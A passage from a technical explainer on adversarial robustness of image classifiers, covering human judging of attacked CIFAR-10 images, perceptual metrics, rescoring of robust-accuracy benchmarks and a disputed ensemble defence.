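Some of these images were hard to recognise even before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues write that people's accuracy was "25% lower" on the attacked images than on the clean ones. This could mean 25 percentage points or a quarter lower, so people labelled either about 89% or about 85% of the clean images correctly.

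The readings are close enough to allow an estimate. Each person made roughly 300 to 400 errors on the clean images, about a third of the 954 they made on the attacked ones. The attack therefore added about 560 to 660 errors per person, or 5.6% to 6.6% of the test set, rather than the 9.5% obtained by counting all 954.

It is harder to say how many of the 727 invalid images were already illegible before the attack. An image fails the validity rule only if at least two of the three people mislabel it. The clean versions drew between 900 and 1,200 wrong answers, so at most 450 to 600 of them could have failed. The attack therefore made at least about 130 images invalid, and probably many more, because this estimate assumes the worst case. The researchers could get a more precise number by applying their rule to the labels they collected for the clean images.

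The model labels 93.68% of clean test images correctly, so it had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack. AutoAttack normally skips images that a model already gets wrong. Unless the team changed this, 632 of the "attacked" images shown to the judges were identical to the clean ones, and the attack did not cause any invalid images among them.

### How the design could shift the count

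All three judges belonged to the team that ran the study. They knew CIFAR-10, whose blurry thumbnails are easier to read with practice, so outside judges might have missed more of the original labels and produced a higher count. But people who expect an attack to fool them may give up on a picture too early, which would make the count too high. Tiredness over 5,258 pictures would have the same effect. With only three judges, it is hard to tell which effect was stronger.

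Because the judges could not answer "no recognisable class", lucky guesses made some invalid pictures count as valid. The confidence rating was supposed to limit this, but the instructions reserved "low" for pictures whose label was very hard to deduce. One person who found a picture difficult, but not very difficult, could make it count as valid by guessing correctly. Adding GPT-4 also lowered the count of invalid pictures, because its correct answers could make a picture count as valid but its errors could not make one count as invalid.

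Showing the attacked version first was sensible, because people couldn't recognise it from having just seen the clean one. But each clean version then revealed what the attack had changed, and over thousands of pairs people may have learned to recognise images despite the changes, which would make the count of 727 too low. Seeing the same scene a second time could also make accuracy on the clean images too high, while sticking with a wrong first answer would make it too low. These effects matter for the estimate of how many errors the attack caused, but they don't directly affect the count of 727, because the validity rule ignores the clean labels.

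The choice of images probably matters most, because the judges saw only pictures on which one model had failed. Nobody checked the other 7,371, which would include any attacked image that no longer showed its original class but still got the original label from the model, so the true number of invalid images in this model's test could be higher than 727. The number could be lower for a different model, since attacks on less robust networks seem to change what people see less often. The researchers point out that because the attack targeted the network, 90.46% does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them.

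To bring in more judges, the team put 25 of the images online as the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*. Visitors label each attacked picture, then the clean one, and then see the answer. The quiz can show whether outsiders agree with the three original judges on those images, but it can't improve the estimate of how common invalid images are. Its opening page also shows visitors a horse that an attack has made people see as a dog, so they know what to expect.

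### Separate groups of judges

An earlier experiment avoided several of these problems by using outside judges and showing the clean and attacked images to different people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, recruited 399 people online for three studies, one per norm. For the ℓ∞ study, they drew 100 CIFAR-10 test images at random and attacked an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues with a bound of 0.1, or about 25/255.

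The researchers made two attacked versions of each image. They used PGD for both, but after every step they also adjusted the image's structural similarity index (SSIM), a score for how closely two images match in local brightness, contrast and pattern. They kept the SSIM high in one version, to make the change hard to see, and low in the other, to mislead people as well as the network. Each participant labelled 25 images of one kind, at three display sizes, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

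| Pictures | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 4.45 |
| Attacked, high SSIM | 79% | 3.98 |
| Attacked, low SSIM | 36% | 3.04 |

The two attacks had the same bound, yet people's accuracy differed by 43 percentage points. The number of images that become invalid at a given ε therefore depends heavily on how the attack changes them within that bound. An ordinary PGD attack does not take SSIM into account, so people's accuracy on its images would probably fall between the two.

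In the MNIST part of the experiment, a researcher edited digits by hand, changing about 4% of the pixels. People gave the original label only 3% of the time, with an average confidence of 4.19, so most of them clearly saw a different digit. On the CIFAR-10 images with low SSIM, confidence fell along with accuracy, which suggests that many of these images were ambiguous rather than deceptive.

Choosing images at random is an advantage over the later study, because the results don't depend on where one model failed. But 25/255 is about three times the standard bound. Sharif and colleagues thought it might be impossible to fool people at lower bounds, but the deceptive images at 8/255 are evidence that it is possible for some photographs. Their experiment also didn't let people answer "no recognisable class", and they reported averages over 100 images without saying which ones became invalid.

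### Crowd studies that ask a different question

Other researchers have developed better ways to run such experiments, though often to test whether people notice a change. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) present the most thorough protocol in *SCOOTER*. In a study of 346 people, they tested attacks with no norm limit, such as recolouring part of an ImageNet photograph.

Unlike three people labelling pictures for their own project, the participants were screened. They had to pass a colour-vision test and then pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers included six attention checks, such as a photograph with written instructions to choose a particular answer, and excluded anyone who failed two. The first experiment's data included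 74 of its 128 recruits.

Fazlija and colleagues also use a stricter statistical test than usual. When an ordinary significance test finds no difference between two sets of ratings, the ratings may be similar, or the study may have had too few participants. Their equivalence test treats an attack as imperceptible only if the data show that the average ratings differ by less than 0.2. All six attacks failed this test, and the best one averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment.

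However, the participants in this study did not say what the images showed. An attacked photo of a cat can look obviously edited and still clearly show a cat, or look unedited and show a dog. The researchers' definition of a successful attack requires the most common human label to stay the same, but the ratings don't test this. The researchers describe the images from one attack as entirely new and only vaguely similar to the originals, so some of those may well be invalid.

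The protocol could be adapted to test validity by asking people to choose a class for each image, or "none of these", and comparing how often they choose the original class before and after the attack. The equivalence test would then show whether the attack had left the labels practically unchanged. One SCOOTER experiment costs about £215 and yields 5,000 ratings. At that price per rating, having ten outside judges label every clean and attacked picture in the CIFAR-10 study would cost roughly £2,300.

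*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) also examines whether people notice perturbations. People almost always missed the smallest ones but detected larger ones fairly consistently. These results help in judging how stealthy an attack is, but not whether it has changed the image's class.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid geometric patterns over photographs from ten ImageNet classes and asked six people to name the class of 25 pictures at each of four strengths, including one with no pattern. People were right more than 93% of the time at every strength, and the researchers concluded that the attack produces valid images. That conclusion is reasonable for the attack as a whole, but an average just above 93% could still include one picture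 in 25 that everybody got wrong, and that picture would be invalid.

### Vision-language models as judges

Human labels are slow to collect, so it would help if an AI model could supply them, but GPT-4's result on the CIFAR-10 images is discouraging. Using GPT-4 as the only judge and counting each of its wrong answers as an invalid image would have given 1,469 invalid images, about twice as many as the researchers' rule gave. In a preliminary trial, telling GPT-4 that some images might have been attacked improved its accuracy by only about 5%.

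It isn't clear how much of this was due to the attack. Unlike the people, GPT-4 did not label the clean versions as well, so its errors may come partly from the tiny, blurry originals. The study also used an early version of GPT-4, and far stronger models have appeared since.

A stronger model would not automatically be a better judge of validity. Suppose a new model gave the original label on all 2,629 attacked pictures because it could detect traces of the original object that no person can see. Hundreds of those pictures would still be invalid by the study's definition, and the model would have missed all of them. A model's value as a judge depends on how often it gives the same answer as people, including when people get the original label wrong or see nothing.

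Fazlija and colleagues checked a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, against people in this way, but on whether images looked edited instead of which class they showed. GPT-4o rated about 96% of real photographs as real. It rated 89% to 95% of the altered pictures as modified for four of the six attacks, but only 61% and 29% for the other two. People also found the attack with the 29% rate hardest to spot, but on average they still rated its pictures as modified, while GPT-4o rated them as real. Rating all the pictures from one attack would cost at most about $5, so GPT-4o is useful for a first check. However, it was least reliable on subtle changes, where a judge is most needed.

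### LPIPS and other perceptual metrics

A perceptual metric needs no judge at all. It takes two images and returns a number that is supposed to reflect how different they look to people. The most common one in this field is LPIPS, which works in three steps:

1. Run both images through the same neural network and record the features, the values that its internal layers compute at each position in the image.
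2. Scale the features to a common size and take the squared difference between the two images at each position.
3. Average the differences within each layer and add up the layers.

In its simplest form, with φ_l standing for the scaled features in layer l,

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ over layers l of the average over positions of ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(x′)‖².

The early layers of the network used by LPIPS respond to edges and textures, and the later layers respond to larger parts of objects, so LPIPS can distinguish between changes that are the same size under a pixel-by-pixel norm. The LPIPS score depends on which network computes the features.

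An ordinary network works well for measuring whether people notice a change. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports on a human study of seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an older network trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how perceptible people found the attacks.

Addepalli and colleagues tested whether LPIPS can detect changes of class in CIFAR-10 images. They compared images they treated as label-changing, made by attacking an adversarially trained network, with images they treated as label-preserving, made by attacking an ordinary network. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet overlapped too much to tell the two groups apart, but those computed with an adversarially trained network separated them effectively.

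A made-up example shows why this might happen. Suppose an attacker adds a faint, meaningless pattern to one cat image and lengthens the cat's snout in another, using perturbations of the same norm. An ordinary network is sensitive to both changes and might return distances of 0.30 and 0.35. A robust network is much less sensitive to the pattern and might return 0.05 and 0.35. A cut-off of 0.2 would flag both images with the ordinary network, but only the longer-snouted cat with the robust one.

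But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the images were grouped according to which network had been attacked, and no human judge labelled them. An attack on a robust network has to shift that network's features to succeed, while an attack on an ordinary network doesn't have to shift the robust network's features. LPIPS computed with a robust network would therefore tend to separate the groups even if people still saw the original class in every image. The comparison shows that robust LPIPS can recognise attacks on robust networks, but only suggests that it can recognise invalid images.

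Addepalli and colleagues also trained a separate network to tell label-changing perturbations from harmless ones. For the label-changing examples, they paired each image with a perturbation made for it by attacking a robust model. They then shuffled these perturbations among the images to create the harmless examples. The network thus learned whether a perturbation follows the shapes in the image. This method has a similar weakness, since a perturbation can closely follow a cat's outline and still leave it looking like a cat.

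Older metrics such as SSIM have more basic faults. Sharif and colleagues found that photographs of two different animals had an SSIM of 0.89 out of 1, while a photograph of one of the animals and a noisy copy of it had an SSIM of only 0.77. Any SSIM cut-off low enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow the change of animal. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested a wider range of measures on people and found that none of them, including SSIM, every pixel norm and a distance based on a deep network's features, matched human perception.

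The SCOOTER results are similar for newer metrics. Of the six attacks, people rated the images from one of the recolouring attacks as the most obviously modified, but a combined score from eight automatic measures ranked that attack best. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 metrics with the human ratings image by image. Even the best metric's correlation with the ratings was rarely above 0.3.

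Attackers can also target a metric such as LPIPS directly, because it is computed by a neural network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tests metrics that compare two images to find which is closer to a third. Changes too small for people to see often reversed a metric's result but not people's judgment. A metric that works on ordinary attacked images could therefore fail on images designed to evade it.

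The 2,629 labelled pairs from the CIFAR-10 study would allow a more direct test of robust LPIPS. If the metric detects invalid images, the 727 invalid images should be farther from their clean versions than the 1,902 valid ones. All the images come from the same attack on the same robust network, so differences between attacked networks could not explain such a result.

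## How invalid images affect robust-accuracy scores

The usual scoring counts all 727 invalid images from the CIFAR-10 study as errors, even where the model and most of the people gave the same answer. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend that evaluators have people identify invalid images and then leave those images out of the test. This raises their best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

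### Rescoring one model

Leaving out the invalid images changes only the denominator:

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

This rule treats ambiguous and deceptive images alike, even though the model agreed with most of the people on the deceptive ones. An evaluator could therefore count the roughly 284 deceptive images as correct and exclude only the 443 ambiguous ones.

| Rule | Correct | Total | Score |
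|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 7,371 | 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Credit deceptive images, count ambiguous ones as errors | 7,655 | 10,000 | 76.6% |
| Leave out all invalid images | 7,371 | 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Credit deceptive images, leave out ambiguous ones | 7,655 | 9,557 | 80.1% |

The last rule comes closest to measuring whether the model agrees with the oracle, but its score of 80.1% is a little too high because it also drops every image in which most people saw one new class and the model chose another. If 50 of the 443 images were like this, the score would be 79.7%. The judges' voting rule affects the score more. Other voting rules would give between about 420 and 1,220 invalid images, and the score after removing them would range from 76.9% to 84.0%.

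The judges accepted as valid 1,902 of the 2,629 images that the model got wrong. With the invalid images removed, the model still fails on about a fifth of the remaining 9,273.

Leaving out the invalid images hardly changes the accuracy gap between the model and people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that leaving them out raises average human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The model's accuracy rises by nearly as much, so the model is 16.8 points behind people before the correction and 17.0 points behind after it.

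Part of the rise in the human figure comes from using the same people's answers both to choose which images to leave out and to calculate the new estimate. Suppose three judges label 800 pictures by tossing a coin between "cat" and "dog", and an evaluator keeps only the pictures that at least two of them got right. On average that leaves 400 pictures, on which the judges are right 75% of the time instead of 50%, though these pictures are no clearer than the rest. A second group of judges would give a fairer estimate. Both human figures also assume that people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, so Bartoldson and colleagues present the figures as upper bounds.

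### Outdated labels among the successes

The judges checked only the images scored as model failures, so an image still counts as a success if the model kept the original label after the attack had made that label wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues found such cases on MNIST.

Let s be the number of these cases among the 7,371 successes. An evaluator who leaves them out, as with the invalid failures, gets a score of

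(7,371 − s) / (9,273 − s),

and one who counts them as errors gets

(7,371 − s) / 9,273.

With s = 300, the two scores are 78.8% and 76.3%. Under the second rule, the correction would leave the score unchanged if s were 536, or about 7% of the model's successes. The first rule is much less sensitive to s, and the correction would leave the score unchanged only if 28% of the successes were invalid, the same share as among the failures.

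Nobody has measured s. It is harder to measure than the 727 because, in each success, the model kept its answer on all the perturbations AutoAttack tried, so there is no single attacked image to inspect. An evaluator could show judges the perturbed image that came closest to changing the model's answer, but this would give only a minimum for s, because AutoAttack does not search for images that change people's answers.

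### Photographs that also have a valid attack

The correction can also remove genuine failures. It excludes a photograph if the one attacked version that the judges saw was invalid, but robust accuracy depends on every perturbation within the bound. Once AutoAttack finds a perturbation that fools the model, it does not look for another that would leave the image easier for people to recognise. It may have turned a cat into a bird when a gentler change would have fooled the model and left a recognisable cat. Removing the photograph then hides a real weakness in the model.

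A definition that avoids this would call the model robust on an image if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and O(x + δ) = y.

Only valid perturbations count here, and every originally recognisable photograph stays in the test. The model's score returns to 73.71% if all 727 photographs also have a valid attack, and is 80.98% (8,098 out of 10,000) if none of them does.

The true figure may lie well below the upper end. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments on larger photographs, people typically needed changes about twice as large as robust models did before they abandoned the original class. If that holds for CIFAR-10, many of the 727 photographs have a weaker perturbation that fools only the model. A simple test would be to shrink each of the 727 perturbations until the model only just gives a wrong answer, then show the results to judges. Attacks that try to preserve the original label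 could search for valid perturbations more thoroughly.

### One cleaned test set for every model

The 9,273 remaining photographs would probably favor this model in comparisons with others. The 727 removed photographs are all failures of this model, so it loses no successes when they are removed, but another model probably would. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a smaller network that scores 71.59% under AutoAttack. If it kept the original label on 110 of the 727 photographs, its score on the cleaned set would be 7,049 / 9,273, or 76.0%. Its distance from the larger network would grow from 2.1 to 3.5 points, although neither network had changed.

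The list would also be incomplete for the smaller network, because an attack on that network could invalidate photographs that are not among the 727. Judging every model's images separately solves this but takes thousands of human answers per model. It also leaves each model with a different set of photographs, so the difference between a score of 80% and one of 78% might come from the photographs rather than the models. A compromise would be to judge the attacked images of several models and leave out any photograph that became invalid for at least one of them. Those models would then share a test set, though a new model would still need its own check.

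### Label errors in benchmarks of hard images

Similar problems arise on clean images. Researchers often build hard benchmarks by keeping the images that existing models get wrong. This also keeps mislabelled images, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which other researchers had relabelled. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one family got wrong, the share was 61%. Guo relates the quantities by

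θ = π × c / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of images that pass the filter, c is the share of mislabelled images that pass it, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the images that pass. With π = 11.1%, f = 3.8% and θ = 61%, c comes to about 21%. Only about 1.7% of the correctly labelled images passed, so a mislabelled image was roughly twelve times as likely to end up in the "hard" set.

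An attacked model's failures act as the same kind of filter. For Bartoldson and colleagues' model, f is 26.3% and θ is 27.7%, but π and c are unknown because nobody inspected the successes. If every invalid image was a failure, then c = 100%, π = 7.3%, and simple removal eliminates all the invalid images. The lower c is, the more invalid images remain in the test as successes.

Guo's work also shows how much a one-sided correction can exaggerate. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that one model failed to classify in any of 324 crops. By Guo's count, 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo rescored those images in two ways:

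- Lenient scoring accepts the classes that the relabelling found in the picture and still accepts the old label. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%.
- Strict scoring accepts only the classes that the relabelling found, and leaves out images with no ImageNet class. The same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%.

Strict scoring counted 26% of the model's former errors as correct, which raised its score by about 9 points. It also counted 13% of the model's former successes as errors, because the model had named classes that were not in the picture, and this lowered the score by about 8 points. Leaving out only the invalid images that a model got wrong resembles lenient scoring, since neither can lower the score.

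The loss on the successes could be much smaller for attacked images. ImageNet models probably learned some of the same labelling mistakes from their training data, which helps them match wrong labels in the test. A robust network can match an outdated label only if it resists a change that people notice, which may be rare at 8/255. Guo also found that strict scoring moved the ten best models by at most two places, even though it changed how many individual answers were scored.

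For CIFAR-10, Guo used about 50 human votes per clean image and counted a label as wrong if another class got the most votes. By this measure, 0.8% of the test set, or about 80 images, had wrong labels. Even if the robust model failed on all of them, they would explain only about a ninth of the 727 invalid images.

### The argument for a 90% ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, which is that no amount of computing power would raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 much above 90%. Their argument has four steps:

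1. As networks and training sets grow, the loss on attacked images falls towards a floor above zero.
2. That floor corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.
3. People also label about 90% of attacked images correctly.
4. People fall short because some of the images are invalid, so invalid images probably explain the networks' limit too.

The first step rests on a scaling law, a formula for how performance depends on the size of the network and the amount of training data. The researchers trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted

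L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss on attacked test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

Those values assume perfect synthetic images. The researchers measure image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is 0 when the two match. When FID is above 0, they multiply E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28. The best generator in the study had an FID of 1.65.

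A second fit, a straight line, converts loss to accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

These formulas do well on the researchers' best model, which has more parameters than any network used in the fit. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with an FID of about 1.75. The network term is then about 0.06, the data term 0.07 and the floor 0.56, for a loss of 0.70 and an accuracy of about 73.5%. The model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. (The fit uses a 40-step PGD attack, under which accuracy tends to be about a point higher, so the prediction is slightly low.)

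The same sum shows how far the ceiling is from anything the researchers observed. With unlimited parameters and data of the same quality, the loss would be 0.56 and the accuracy about 83%. Only perfect synthetic images bring the floor down to 0.48:

1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.90.

About six points of the 90% therefore depend on training data better than any in the study. The researchers also fitted another formula for the effect of data quality, using more of their training runs. It gives E = 0.52, which lowers the ceiling on the same line to about 87%. Under AutoAttack, both ceilings would probably be about a point lower.

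Converting loss to accuracy also requires a long extrapolation. The researchers fitted the line to networks trained on their best synthetic dataset. By the scaling law, the largest of these had a loss of about 0.73 and an accuracy of about 71%, so the line must be extended from there to a loss of 0.48. The relationship cannot stay linear indefinitely, since at a loss of 0.3 the line gives an accuracy of 103%.

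A floor on the loss also doesn't imply a floor on errors. The loss in these fits combines the error on clean images with a penalty for different outputs on the attacked versions. A network that classifies every image correctly still has a positive loss if it is less than fully confident. These networks were trained with label smoothing, which sets a target of about 91% confidence in the right class instead of 100%. A network that hit this target on every image would make no errors but have a loss of about 0.09, or about 0.50 if the test loss also used the smoothed targets. In the second case, a fitted floor of 0.48 would be compatible with perfect accuracy.

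The evidence that robust accuracy improves slowly with scale is stronger than the evidence for exactly where its ceiling lies. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current methods would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations to reach human performance, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Training their best model took a little over 10^21 operations.

### Whether people and networks share a limit

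The match between 90% and 90.46% is only approximate. The networks' ceiling ranges from 86% to 90%, depending on the formula and the attack. The human figure, 90.46%, includes mistakes on valid images, which account for about 328 of the average person's 954 errors. If only invalid images limited accuracy, the ceiling would be 100% minus their share of the test set, or 92.7%.

That share comes from attacks on a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, and it could be quite different for a network at the ceiling. Such a network would classify every validly perturbed image correctly, so AutoAttack could succeed only by making an image invalid. This might be possible for many photographs on which valid perturbations already fool the current network. The ceiling would then be lower than 92.7%, and its agreement with the current human figure would be a coincidence.

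Invalid images limit the score only of a network that changes its answer when people do. A network that keeps the original label on every attacked image scores 100%, even if people would relabel many of those images. The classifier that Yang and colleagues built from distances between photographs would keep the original label on all the CIFAR-10 images they measured. The human study therefore shows at most that a network with perfect robust accuracy would disagree with people on some images, not that perfect robust accuracy is impossible.

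If invalid images cause the ceiling on the networks' robust accuracy, refitting the scaling law on valid images alone should raise it close to 100%. Repeating the study at 2/255 should do the same, because attacks that small should make far fewer images invalid. If the ceiling stayed near 90% in both tests, that would suggest that the training method or the network design was the cause instead. Without these tests, the agreement is weak evidence of a common cause, because limits with different origins could easily fall within a few points of each other.

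### A weak defence with some human-like errors

Once some failures turn out to be invalid, people may excuse others without checking them. A dispute over a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere illustrates this risk. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed the defence in 2024 to make networks robust without adversarial training. The network receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and makes predictions from its intermediate layers as well as its last one. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that one very confident layer cannot determine the result alone.

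In November 2024, four researchers reported an attack that cut the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Fort (2025) found a bug in the attack, described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the clean image. The total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after 20. The four researchers acknowledged the mistake.

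Fort then attacked a stronger version of the defence within the correct bound. One attack changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" and another changed it from "sea" to "mountain". At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience both images and asked them to choose from a limited set of classes. Most people gave the same wrong answers as the model. Fort argues that benchmarks should not automatically count such cases as failures.

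The two images may well be deceptive, but they don't show how common such images are. The designer of the defence chose them, the short list of classes made the wrong answers easier to pick, and the note doesn't include vote counts or results for the clean versions. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for the stronger version, so many failures still need explaining.

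In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues fixed the bug and retested the publicly available version. They used 100 test images from each dataset, kept every change within 8/255 and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
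| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result when combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

AutoAttack did poorly because of gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points towards nearby images that fool the model. The defence's random noise and CrossMax made the loss jump up and down from one point to the next. The researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that copy, and tried the resulting images on the real defence. They also rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have a successful perturbation nearby. The original evaluation found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to show that the defence worked.

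Invalid images cannot plausibly explain a fall in the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11%. The defence failed on about 89 of the 100 CIFAR-10 images. If 27.7% of those failures were invalid, as for Bartoldson and colleagues' model, excluding them would raise the defence's accuracy from 11% to about 15%. About 82 of the 89 would have to be invalid to restore it to 62%. In Zhang and colleagues' displayed examples, some changes clearly resemble the new class, such as a cat that became a dog, but others do not.

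The defence also shows that perceptually aligned gradients are poor evidence of robustness. Even though the network is not very robust, an unlimited attack that starts from a blank image and aims for "cat" produces an image with cat-like features.

Fort's later work gives little support for treating networks' errors as human-like in general. Salvatore and colleagues, including Fort, write that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. They also tested CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions. The images it matched strongly to a string of random letters varied in about as many directions as those it matched to descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". To a person, the random letters would not describe any picture.

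### Evidence for a claim of invalidity

Before claiming that an attack has made images invalid, researchers should check that the images are within the bound. After the bug, Zhang and colleagues saved their attacked images to disk and used a separate program to evaluate them against the original defence and data. That program can also confirm that no pixel value differs from the clean image by more than 8/255.

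The attack has to suit the defence. For the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, running only AutoAttack and then excluding failures on invalid images would have raised the robust-accuracy score above 62%, when the real figure was 11%.

Judges should see either all the failures or a random sample of them. If 28 of 100 randomly chosen failures are invalid, the true share is probably between 19% and 37%. A sample of 400 with the same share would narrow the range to about 24% to 32%. Judging a sample of successes, using the strongest attacks that the model resisted, would help show whether the original labels often no longer fit those images.

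People outside the research team should judge the perturbed images, with a "none of these" option, and a different group should label the clean versions. If an image is invalid, the evaluator should look for a valid perturbation of the same photograph before discounting the model's error. Publishing both the ordinary and corrected scores, with the images and votes, would let other researchers apply a different rule for validity.

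### The leaderboard in 2026

On 2 April 2026, RobustBench still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' model first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bunzel found no entries from after 2024 on that list. The second model, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network after training. It scores higher than the original network under AutoAttack, but it ranks second because it scores lower under an attack adapted to it, and RobustBench uses the lowest score that anyone has found. On 3 April, RobustBench ranked a network from 2023 first for CIFAR-100, with MeanSparse again second.

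| Dataset | Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues, largest network | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | Network from 2023 with 50 million synthetic images | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The leaderboard has a column that marks models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, but no column for invalid images. Evidence that an attack changed what a picture shows has no effect on a model's listed score. The scores of the top two CIFAR-10 models differ by only 61 images, while judges found 727 invalid images for the top model alone.

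## Attacks designed to preserve the original label

Removing invalid images from a score corrects the test only after the attack has produced them. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that the attack itself should change, and that attacks "should only produce valid images that abide by the original label". They did not build such an attack. It would have to solve this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and O(x + δ) = y.

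These attacks add a condition on O to the usual norm bound. A computer can't check this condition, because O stands for people's judgment. An attacker also can't ask people at every step, since PGD takes ten or more steps per image and Square Attack up to 5,000. Researchers have instead replaced O with something easier to compute. A replacement that is too strict rules out perturbations that leave the label intact, which makes the model look more robust than it is, while one that is too loose still allows invalid images.

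### Smaller and individual radii

The simplest replacement is a smaller ε. Fewer images should change class at 4/255 than at 8/255, but the lower limit also rules out every perturbation between the two that preserves the label. Judges accepted as valid 1,902 of the 2,629 failures of Bartoldson and colleagues' model, so lowering the limit for every photograph would probably exclude many valid failures to remove the 727 invalid ones.

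A separate limit for each photograph would be more precise:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε(x), with ε(x) just below the smallest change that makes the original label stop fitting.

No invalid image can lie within ε(x), but finding ε(x) requires O. Addepalli and colleagues, who credit Balaji and colleagues with noticing that the limit varies between images, suggest contrast as a guide. An attacker could choose a radius based on a photograph's contrast and run PGD within it, but nobody seems to have calibrated contrast against human labels. Addepalli and colleagues used contrast only to sort test images into groups. Even a perfect radius would be too strict, because a single class-changing perturbation of size 5/255 would rule out every harmless perturbation of size 6/255.

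Minimum-norm attacks offer a partial solution. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine many such attacks to test models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y, with all pixel values between 0 and 1.

If a change of 3/255 is enough to fool the model, the attacker stops there instead of using the full 8/255, so people are more likely to recognise the result. However, the objective doesn't require the original label to still fit. Scionis and colleagues also use the attacks to rank models. They plot each model's accuracy against the size of the perturbation and measure how far the curve falls short of the best accuracy at each size. For robust CIFAR-10 networks, this includes sizes well above 8/255. At 16/255, where Addepalli and colleagues saw some images begin to change class, one network they tested still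 gave about 20% of images their original label. Ranking models by the whole curve can therefore reward them for keeping labels that no longer fit.

### Why another pixel norm would not be enough

If ℓ∞ is a poor guide to what people see, a different norm might seem a natural replacement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tested the whole family

‖δ‖_p = (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

which includes the ℓ2 norm and approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. The researchers altered photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat in ten ways each. Participants strengthened each change step by step with an arrow key and stopped when they could just see a difference. The analysis kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

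The main test does not require knowing p. If a change moves s values by a steps each, its norm is a × s^(1/p), so two changes with the same s and a have the same norm whatever p is. If any of these norms matched perception, people would notice both changes at the same a. The researchers changed 288 red values in the cat photograph. People typically noticed the change at 62 steps out of 255 when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 steps when they were around the cat's eyes, a difference that no choice of p can explain.

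Distances between a network's features did not match when people noticed a change either. For the macaw, people typically noticed scattered red dots at a distance of 1.8 and a PGD perturbation at 13.6. The pixel norm with p = 3 was the closest match of all the measures, but the distance at which people noticed a change still varied considerably from one kind of change to another.

This study measured when people notice a change. People can notice that a cat's eyes look odd and still see a cat, so the study does not directly show that every norm fails to predict changes of class. But a pixel norm ignores where the changes are, and location presumably matters for recognition too. Altering the pixels that form a cat's ears should affect its apparent class more than altering the same number of pixels in the carpet.

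### A perceptual penalty

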